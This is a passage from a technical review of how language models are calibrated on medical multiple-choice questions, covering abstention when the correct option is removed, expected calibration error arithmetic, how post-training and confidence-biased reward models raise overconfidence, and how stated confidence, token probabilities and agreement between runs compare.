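| Guo, Yan and colleagues, JAMA cases | Right option replaced | "None of the Above" | About 30% (GPT-4o), 50% (GPT-5.2) |
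| Guo, Yan and colleagues, JAMA cases | Right option replaced | "I don't know" | 25% (GPT-5.2) |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | Right option replaced | "Insufficient information" | 15.6–38.2% |
| Handler and colleagues, MedQA | Right option removed | Empty choice | 19–45% |
| Handler and colleagues, MedQA | Right option removed, strict prompt | Empty choice | 35–71% |

Removing the right option is a convenient test because it guarantees that every remaining option is wrong. But a careful doctor might not always abstain. Many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* treatment, and the second-best option may seem reasonable when the best is gone. Guo, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how close the wrong options were to the right one.

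The abstention options also differ in meaning. A model that recognises appendicitis but doesn't find it in the list can truthfully choose "None of the Above". "I don't know" would be false, and so would "Insufficient information", because the case description is complete and only the list is faulty. This difference in meaning may explain part of GPT-5.2's drop from 50% to 25%, which Guo, Yan and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to choose options that give the model less authority.

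Some of the failures also occur outside multiple choice. Handler and colleagues tested models on 181 health questions that physicians said needed more context but showed no sign of danger. Models answered 73% to 96% of them without asking for clarification. On another 180 incomplete questions that were potentially urgent, models gave advice without properly directing the patient to care in only 5% to 36% of cases. GPT-5.4 judged these replies, including its own, and had the lowest rate of direct answers on the non-urgent questions, but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, largely agreed with its verdicts.

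### How far the scoring explains the habit

Kalai and colleagues show what a rational test-taker would do under a given scoring rule, but not that benchmark scores made models behave this way. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar questions with similar rewards, or use its scores to choose between versions of the model. Both probably happen, but the theorem does not establish how strong the effect is.

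The experiments don't settle whether scoring is the cause either. The theorem assumes that abstaining earns nothing, but in most of these tests abstaining was the correct response, and the instructions often explained when to do it. A test-taker who used those instructions to choose the best response would have abstained far more often than the models did. If scoring is the cause, it must have given the models a habit of answering that persists after the rules change.

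The habit may also have other causes. Guo, Yan and colleagues attribute it to training on human feedback, which rewards replies that people find helpful. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring and adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suspect that models have mostly seen tasks in which a correct answer exists. These explanations can all be true. Telling them apart would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, but Guo, Yan and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models.

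The effect of wording fits more than one of these explanations. "None of the Above" is sometimes the correct answer on an exam, while "I don't know" almost never earns a point. A model trained to score well on exams would therefore avoid "I don't know" more than "None of the Above", and so would a model trained to please people who dislike hedging.

Changing the scoring would also not stop an overconfident model from answering too often, even if the model followed the threshold rule perfectly. The rule tells a model to compare t with its probability of being right, but the model has only its own estimate of that probability. Suppose t is 0.75 and a model estimates its chance of being right at 0.8 when the real chance is 0.6. It will answer, because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it will actually lose 0.6 points on average. This may partly explain why the strict prompt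 of Handler and colleagues left so many wrong answers. The prompt asked models to abstain unless they were highly confident, and they may well have been highly confident in those wrong answers.

### What answering everything does to ECE

A model that answers everything keeps in its score the questions that a more cautious model would drop. Let c be the share of questions that the cautious model would answer. Let G₁ be mean confidence minus accuracy on those questions, and G₂ the same gap on the questions it would drop. If every confidence bin is overconfident, or exactly calibrated, the full-coverage ECE is

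ECE = c × G₁ + (1 − c) × G₂.

Imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. It gets 68 of 80 ordinary questions right, which is exactly 85%, and 7 of 20 hard ones, which is 35%. Over all 100 questions its accuracy is 0.75 and its ECE is 0.10. If it declined the 20 hard questions, its ECE would be zero, although its confidence on the remaining answers would be the same as before. (It would need some sign other than its stated confidence to recognise the hard ones.)

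Mariya's results for Qwen2.5-7B show the effect on real questions. If Qwen had answered only the English questions on which its token probability exceeded 0.99, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been at least 0.33. If it had answered only the 20% of all questions on which it was most confident, where it made few errors, its ECE would have been just under 0.10.

Lower coverage can also raise the ECE. The invented model in the first section had an ECE of 0.16 over 100 answers, and its largest gap was among the 60 answers it gave with 0.95 confidence. If it declined the other 40 questions, its error rate would fall from 36% to 25%, but its ECE would rise to 0.20. Abstaining lowers the ECE only if the declined questions have a larger gap than the rest.

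It therefore matters which questions a model declines, as well as how many. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, report that abstention on medical multiple-choice questions is not random, and that it improves reliability but reduces coverage. Two ECE values are hard to compare if one model answered every question and the other answered only some. LLaMA-3.3-70B declined almost no questions, so abstention can't explain why its medical figures differ.

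### When the right option is missing

Removing the right option changes what the ECE measures. Every medical answer is now wrong, so accuracy is zero in every bin and the formula reduces to

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |0 − confidence_b| = mean confidence.

A model that always reports 0.8 confidence and gets 80% of an ordinary exam right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If researchers remove the right option from every question and the model still reports 0.8, its ECE is 0.80. If they remove it from only half of the questions, the ECE is 0.40. Researchers therefore largely determine the result when they choose how many questions to alter.

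This is why such an ECE can't be compared directly with one from an ordinary exam. On an ordinary exam, a model can lower its ECE by matching its confidence to its accuracy, and the error rate caps the part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence. When no question has a right answer, that cap rises to 1, and the model can lower its ECE only by reporting lower confidence. Token probabilities can limit even that. When researchers rescale the probabilities of four options to sum to 1, the highest is at least 0.25, so a model that always picks the highest has an ECE of at least 0.25. AUROC is undefined here because there are no correct answers to rank above the wrong ones.

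Tahermazandarani and colleagues count abstentions as correct, which lowers the ECE below mean confidence. Mistral-7B had a mean confidence of 0.998 and abstained on 23.8% of questions, so its ECE was 0.760. For its medical answers alone, the ECE would have been above 0.99.

When only abstentions counted as correct, GPT-5's mean confidence of 0.691 exceeded its abstention rate by 0.499. Its ECE was 0.600, which is larger than that gap, so some bins were underconfident. Those bins must have contained abstentions with low confidence. It isn't clear what confidence should mean when a model abstains. A model that abstains and reports a confidence of 0.2 because it doubts that it knows the answer is behaving sensibly, but in this ECE it counts as underconfident about its decision to abstain.

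### Answering everything without being overconfident

High coverage and overconfidence often occur together, but neither implies the other. A model can answer every question and assign 30% confidence to its guesses. If about 30% of those guesses are right, the model is well calibrated on them.

GPT-5 was nearly calibrated on the unaltered MedMCQA questions in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. It got 82.8% right with a mean stated confidence of 0.809 and an ECE of 0.040, so it was slightly underconfident on average. Mistral-7B answered the same questions under the same conditions and got 49.8% right with a mean confidence of 0.987. Its ECE was 0.489, just under 0.502, the most that overconfidence alone can produce at that accuracy. The prompt gave neither model a way to abstain, so coverage can't explain the difference in calibration.

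When the right option was missing, GPT-4o abstained about twice as often as GPT-5 but also made more confident errors. It gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 on 42.8% of the questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. A user who checked every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would have caught most of GPT-5's errors but less than a third of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's confidence was still far too high, given that all its answers were wrong.

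The scoring rule better explains why models answer almost every question than why they are overconfident. A grader that checks only the chosen letter ignores confidence, so a model loses no points for choosing B and reporting low confidence in it. Something else must also contribute to overconfidence, possibly reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

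## How post-training can push confidence above accuracy

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. Pre-training penalises overconfidence, but much of reinforcement learning does not.

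### Why predicting text favours calibrated probabilities

Pre-training minimises the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in passages of a certain kind the next token is B in 70% of cases and C in the other 30%. A model that gives B the probability q and C the rest has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

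The expected log loss is smallest, at 0.61, when the model gives B a probability of q = 0.7. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, so a model that is nearly certain of B does much worse than one that treats B and C as equally likely. Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so a base model trained on many exam questions followed by their answers should learn to give each option roughly the probability that it is correct. This works only to the extent that the model has learned those frequencies, and training treats wrong answers in the text as correct.

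Each training passage has one next token, which counts as entirely right. The model learns to give a token a probability of 70% because similar passages continue differently. If training repeats the same examples too often, the model can memorise them and then lower the loss further by moving its probabilities towards 1. It stays highly confident on new examples, where it is less accurate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues described this in image classifiers in 2017. Late in training, the networks became more accurate on test images, but their log loss on those images got worse. SFT also uses log loss but trains on far less text, so this is more likely to happen in SFT than in pre-training.

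OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training. Its calibration plots show the base model close to the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy, and the post-trained model further from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this comparison as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI never released the base version of GPT-4, so later comparisons have mostly used open models.

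### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model faces many questions on which option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, and it cannot tell which questions are the exceptions. If it chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the best policy is to choose A every time. Under log loss, the best probability for A was 0.7.

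Developers usually limit such changes with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D,

where D is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the model's new answers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate scoring model, relies on the same relation. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives DPO's implied reward as β × log(new / old), which is the formula above rearranged, apart from a constant.

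Let the model start out calibrated, with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, so that the expected rewards equal the probabilities. With β = 0.1:

- A: 0.7 × exp(0.7 / 0.1) = 767.6
- B: 0.3 × exp(0.3 / 0.1) = 6.0
- New probability of A: 767.6 / (767.6 + 6.0) = 0.992

The model still prefers A, and A is still right 70% of the time. Its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 0.29.

The training worked, in that a model that picks its answers at random according to its probabilities is now right 69.7% of the time, up from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But a user who always takes the most likely option gets the same answers as before, with less warning when they are wrong.

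The result depends heavily on β. The next table shows where the favoured option ends up from three starting points.

| β | Starts at 0.6 | Starts at 0.7 | Starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.777 | 0.952 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.978 |
| 0.2 | 0.803 | 0.945 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.992 | above 0.999 |

In every row, an option that starts with a higher probability also ends with a higher one. This kind of sharpening can therefore ruin calibration on a set of two-option questions without changing AUROC.

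Real training may not match the example, which assumes that training reaches the optimum, that what the model learns carries over to new questions, and that training teaches the model nothing about which questions are the exceptions. If it did, accuracy would rise too, and some of the added confidence would be justified. The model in the example also answers with a letter straight away, whereas many current models reason at length first, so the reward acts on their reasoning as well as on the letter.

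Real post-training also changes which answers models prefer. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the median post-trained model chose a different option from its base model on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions. The sharpening in the example never changes the preferred answer, so it is at most part of what post-training does.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Developers reward language models for more than correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, the language model will learn to express more confidence.

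Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one is better than the other, and added a random confidence rating to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same reply differed only in their rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even if the reply was the worse one in its original pair. When the better reply had the low rating and the worse reply had the high one, the models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without ratings. Because the ratings were numbers added after the reply, the test gives only indirect evidence about confident wording.

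The same paper provides less clear evidence that this preference makes language models overconfident. The researchers compared SFT models with versions that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning and concluded that calibration got worse. But for Llama 3 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose on five of the six question sets when the model answered directly, but never by more than 0.017.

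Higher accuracy explains much of the fall in ECE. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B went from 54.8% to 73.9% right when it reasoned step by step, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. At the new accuracy, overconfidence alone can produce an ECE of at most 0.261, which would require complete certainty in every answer. So the model was still almost completely certain of its answers, and its ECE fell because more of them were right.

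A variant of the training gives clearer evidence. The researchers kept the ordinary reward model but asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings could directly affect training on those prompts. The table shows ECE for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The last column gives the highest ECE that overconfidence alone could produce at the variant's accuracy.

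| Questions | SFT | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With ratings in training | Limit for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Four professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.559 |
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

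The variant reached or nearly reached its limit on all six sets, so it must have given nearly every answer the highest rating. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, so the ratings had become almost useless for finding errors. The reward model's bias can do great damage when the model scores answers that include stated confidence during training. How often commercial training does this is unknown, and some developers may use rewards that discourage overconfidence.

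None of these sets is a medical exam. The professional subjects come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They probably include some medicine, but the paper pools them.

### Base and post-trained models on medical questions

The most direct medical evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who compared base models with their post-trained versions on MedMCQA questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the option letter and found that the base models were generally better calibrated. Across 12 post-trained models, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.319 and ranged from 0.206 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.504 for Gemma 3 4B.

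*SupportCal* can be combined with *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, which gives the ECE of three of the base models on MedMCQA.

| Model | Base version (*Your Pre-trained LLM*) | Post-trained version (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.070 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 | 0.380 |

Both papers used option probabilities and ten bins, but their prompts and selections of questions may differ. These differences could shift the figures by a few hundredths, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.14, let alone 0.34.

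The older paper also tested Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of post-training, using versions released by the research institute Ai2. On MedMCQA, ECE was 0.149 after SFT and 0.251 after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that a program can check, left ECE at 0.252. The Brier score rose from 0.237 to 0.282 with DPO and did not change in the final stage.

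Most of the measured increase in overconfidence therefore came with preference training. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the sharpening argument, in which rewards for correct answers cause the overconfidence. Perhaps the last stage was too short to matter, or its tasks had too little in common with medical questions. DPO can also sharpen probabilities through the same formula, with human preference as the reward. The comparison doesn't include a base version, so it doesn't show how much overconfidence SFT had already added.

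### The same comparison on general questions

The most complete comparison of base and post-trained models is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU in three forms: the base version, the post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version with its chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option letter.

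| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template raised them by another 0.027 and 1.1 points. Calibration worsened at both steps for every model, but much less for the Llama models than for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. These differences between families suggest that calibration depends heavily on the post-training recipe.

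The paper describes these figures as covering all four options of each question, but they probably describe only the chosen answers, because the Brier score of Gemma 3 4B, 0.416 with the chat template, is higher than scoring all four options could produce at the model's accuracy. Also, 15 of the 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look, and the increase from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B could be noise, although the increase from 0.043 to 0.240 for Qwen3 4B is too large to be noise.

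The chat format also affects how confident models are in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. In stated percentages, the difference was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but it was 11 points for GPT-5.2. A tendency to flatter the user would instead have made models more confident in answers from the user's message.

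Post-training can't account for all overconfidence in stated ratings, because base models also rate themselves badly. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.173. This rose to 0.214 after post-training and to 0.414 with the chat template. The other five base models ranged from 0.348 to 0.521. (These errors include ratings of wrong options that the model would not have chosen, so they are not comparable with the ECE of an ordinary exam.)

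Other work on general questions supports the idea that post-training distorts confidence. *BaseCal* (2026) attributes overconfidence to both instruction tuning and RLHF. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked in base models for a pattern of internal activity that tracks confidence. Adding this pattern to the activity of the post-trained versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. Post-training may therefore leave a usable confidence signal in the model that its stated confidence does not reflect.

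### Evidence that points the other way

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training *improved* calibration. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from a number the model stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which another model scored. Post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC on all three measures at every model size.

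Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large increase in ECE for the same model family, so the methods must matter. Tao and colleagues asked for a reasoned reply and averaged the token probabilities over all of it. That average depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right, whereas the probability of an option letter concerns only the answer. Tao and colleagues also dropped replies in the wrong format, which base models probably produce more often. Their result is a reason not to claim that post-training worsens the calibration of every confidence measure, but it doesn't refute the findings for option letters.

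The older literature is also mixed. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues as showing that alignment training often increases overconfidence. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, cites the same paper as showing that instruction tuning and RLHF can preserve or even improve calibration.

Chhikara's own experiments can't show whether RLHF worsens calibration, because they compare different models instead of the same model with and without RLHF. On SimpleQA with four options, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with RLHF had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.367 and 0.361. Qwen-QwQ-32B, which he classes as having had no RLHF, had an ECE of 0.253. But the Qwen model is four times as large and answered about 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly, and that accuracy gap could account for over half of the difference in ECE.

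Extra reinforcement learning does not always make a model more overconfident. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have usually had more of it, yet Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 was better calibrated on MMLU-Pro with its reasoning mode switched on. Reasoning also cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Switching the mode on adds no training, so part of the benefit must come from the reasoning itself. There is less medical evidence, and the results for DeepSeek-R1-70B changed with the temperature.

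### What would show that post-training causes the medical gap

The decisive test is to compare the base and post-trained versions of one model on the same medical questions, with the same prompt and confidence signal. The comparison should include accuracy and mean confidence as well as ECE, since post-training usually changes accuracy too. Post-training is the cause if confidence is well above accuracy only in the post-trained version, but not if the base version has the same gap. Testing versions saved between the stages would then show whether SFT, preference training or rewards for correct answers widened the gap most.

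The closest evidence from medical questions comes from Luo and colleagues, whose results on MedMCQA make post-training a likely cause of overconfident option probabilities in small and medium-sized models. The evidence that post-training also inflates stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers comes mainly from general questions rather than medical ones.

LLaMA-3.3-70B is harder to test because Meta released only the post-trained version. The nearest substitute is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. On the Finnish health records, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B was underconfident and LLaMA-3.3-70B was overconfident, at almost the same accuracy. Both probably came from the same base model, which suggests that post-training caused the difference and can push confidence too low as well as too high.

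## How the way confidence is extracted changes the result

A language model has no single confidence value, so its calibration error depends on how its confidence is extracted as well as on the model itself. For example, LLaMA-3.3-70B's four medical calibration errors come from three different confidence signals.

### Stated confidence clusters at a few high values

A model writes its stated confidence, such as "90", one token at a time, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process makes the number match how often the model is right.

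Bentegeac and colleagues found that typical confidence ratings were multiples of five, ranging from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. They suggest that models imitate the way people express confidence. The temperature of 0 may have added to the clustering, because at that setting a model writes only its most likely number, even when others are almost as likely.

A signal with so few values can't rank answers well. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.68 for GPT-4o in the paper's abstract, and from 0.51 to 0.70 in its results table. Token probability did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87 in that table. The researchers also looked for the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns show how often six of the nine models answered correctly above and below that cutoff.

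| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Right above / below cutoff, stated | Right above / below cutoff, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 58% / 55% | 82% / 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 61% / 44% | 73% / 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 66% / 52% | 78% / 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 82% / 58% | 96% / 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 84% / 70% | 94% / 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 95% / 79% | 98% / 66% |

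For Llama 3.1 70B, the best cutoff for stated confidence was 85, which let through 90% of the right answers but also 72% of the wrong ones. A token-probability cutoff of 0.99 let through 66% of the right answers and only about 10% of the wrong ones. Both cutoffs would probably do a little worse on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same questions.

The two signals differed less in calibration. Token probability usually had the lower calibration error, but stated confidence sometimes did better in the larger models. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. Its accuracy was 0.89, and assigning that same confidence to every answer would also have scored about 0.10, so its stated confidence was almost no more informative than its overall accuracy.

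The wording of the request also matters. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options instead of rating one answer. It used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. The table shows six of the 12 models.

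| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
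| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Across all 12 models, average confidence barely differed between right answers (76.1%) and wrong ones (74.4%). The paper reports that GPT-4o had the largest difference, at 5.4 points, but the paper's own figures for Llama 3 70B differ by 5.9 points. Qwen2 7B was more confident when it was wrong.

When asked to divide 100% among the possible answers, GPT-4o had a mean confidence almost 11 points below its accuracy, and Llama 3 70B's was 6 points below. But when Naderi and colleagues asked for a single rating from 0 to 10 on a gastroenterology exam, Llama 3 70B's mean confidence was 29 points above its accuracy. Easier questions can't explain the difference, because they should have raised the model's confidence. The likelier reason is that a model dividing 100% has to lower its confidence in its preferred answer to give any to the alternatives.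 This doesn't lower every model's confidence, however, since GPT-4's was 84.1%.

### Token probability works best for a single letter

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A diagnosis of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.66. A longer name for the same disease would usually have an even lower probability. Option letters avoid this problem because each is a single token.

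Confidence scores get worse when they include tokens unrelated to the medical choice. Bentegeac and colleagues also computed perplexity, which depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. The models' replies followed a fixed template, so most of those tokens were boilerplate. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer letter alone. The entropy of the option probabilities did about as well as the letter's probability in nearly all models.

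The letter's probability can still be far too high. Typical values ran from 0.93 for Phi-3-Medium to about 1.00 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and both Gemma 2 models, the best cutoff rounded to 100%, so much of the useful information lies in the last percentage point. The letter's probability also ranked answers poorly when small models answered questions from mainland China, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers think these models saw too little Chinese text in training.

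Token probabilities are also not always available. The study left out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not expose them at the time. It also told models to answer without any additional comment, so the probability of the answer letter had to reflect any uncertainty the model had about the question. When a model reasons first, the letter's probability no longer has to reflect that uncertainty.

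### After written reasoning, the letter is nearly certain

Suppose a model reasons at length before answering a multiple-choice question, and a researcher runs it ten times on the same question. In every run, the model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, but it chooses B six times, C three times and D once. Its measured confidence would be 0.99 if taken from the letter's probability in any single run, but 0.6 if taken from the share of runs that chose B.

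Neither number is a mistake. The 0.99 is the probability of the letter *given the reasoning already on the page*, which has usually named the answer by then, so the letter is little more than a copy. The 0.6 estimates the probability of B given only the question. The two are related by

P(B | question) = sum over r of P(r | question) × P(B | question, r),

where r stands for each piece of reasoning that the model might write. In the example, most of the doubt is in which reasoning the model writes, and the final letter doesn't show it. Averaging B's probability over all ten runs would give about 0.6, but that takes ten runs.

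Suppose that on questions like this one, B is right 60% of the time, C 30% and D 10%, exactly matching how often the model chooses each letter over many runs. A single run is then right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while its letter has a probability of 0.99. The model is still overconfident by 0.53.

Some evidence of this effect comes from MMLU, the general exam collection. *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization* (2025), a different work from Testoni and Calixto's similarly titled paper, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 63.9% to 70.1% but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer letter's probability from 0.005 to 0.038. Both errors are small, and the rise alone doesn't show whether confidence became too high or too low.

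High confidence after reasoning can also be justified. If all ten runs reach B for good reasons, 0.99 may be about right. Tao and colleagues found better calibration with reasoning when they averaged over the whole reply. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) splits replies to maths problems into reasoning tokens and answer tokens, and compares confidence measures built from different parts. A medical paper that reports "token probability" for a reasoning model should state which part of the reply it used.

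### Agreement between repeated runs

When a model answers directly with a letter, repeated runs add little information about its confidence. At a temperature of 1, each run is a random draw from the letter probabilities, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of probabilities that could be read exactly from a single run. Repeated runs are useful when the model reasons before answering, when the answer is free text, or when the developer hides the probabilities.

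The temperature also changes the measured confidence, even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model that answers directly gives three options the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, which raises the top option to 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78. At a temperature of 0, every run should give the same answer, so agreement between runs should always be 1.

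Small numbers of runs also exaggerate how consistently a model answers, because researchers report the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the more common one's share of ten runs averages 0.62 instead of 0.50.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that agreement among a model's sampled answers will be calibrated when the model is a base model and can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. Medical studies mostly test post-trained models, and a model that needs to reason its way to a diagnosis may be unable to predict its answer in advance. The theory therefore offers little assurance that agreement is calibrated in those models.

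The most recent comparison, *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026), tested four newer models on 94 cases with images and five possible answers. It ran each case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and did not test token probabilities. In the table, stated confidence comes from the first reply, while agreement and the rescaled entropy score come from all 20.

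| Model | Accuracy of majority answer | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.723 | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5 | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.140 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.553 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.377 |

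Agreement ranked answers clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini 3 Pro. For the other three models, the differences were well within the margin of error, and for GPT-4o neither signal was reliably better than chance. GPT-5's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its agreement. The poor reputation of stated confidence comes largely from older models. These results suggest that it doesn't apply equally to all newer ones, but 94 cases are too few to be sure.

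Entropy had a lower ECE than agreement in every row, although both came from the same 20 runs. Han and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in how the answers spread out. A simpler explanation is that entropy usually gives a lower confidence score. In the first section's ten-run example, agreement gave 0.70 and entropy 0.42. Almost any method that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE of an overconfident model, but it would make an underconfident model's calibration worse. The AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.015, so the spread added little to how well the scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

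The same caution applies to the researchers' preferred score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its mean stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with a mean rating of 80%, A scores 0.48. This score had the lowest ECE for three of the four models (0.098 for GPT-5), but multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a result lower than either. It also had the highest AUROC for three models, which the lower numbers can't explain. The researchers devised the score after seeing the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

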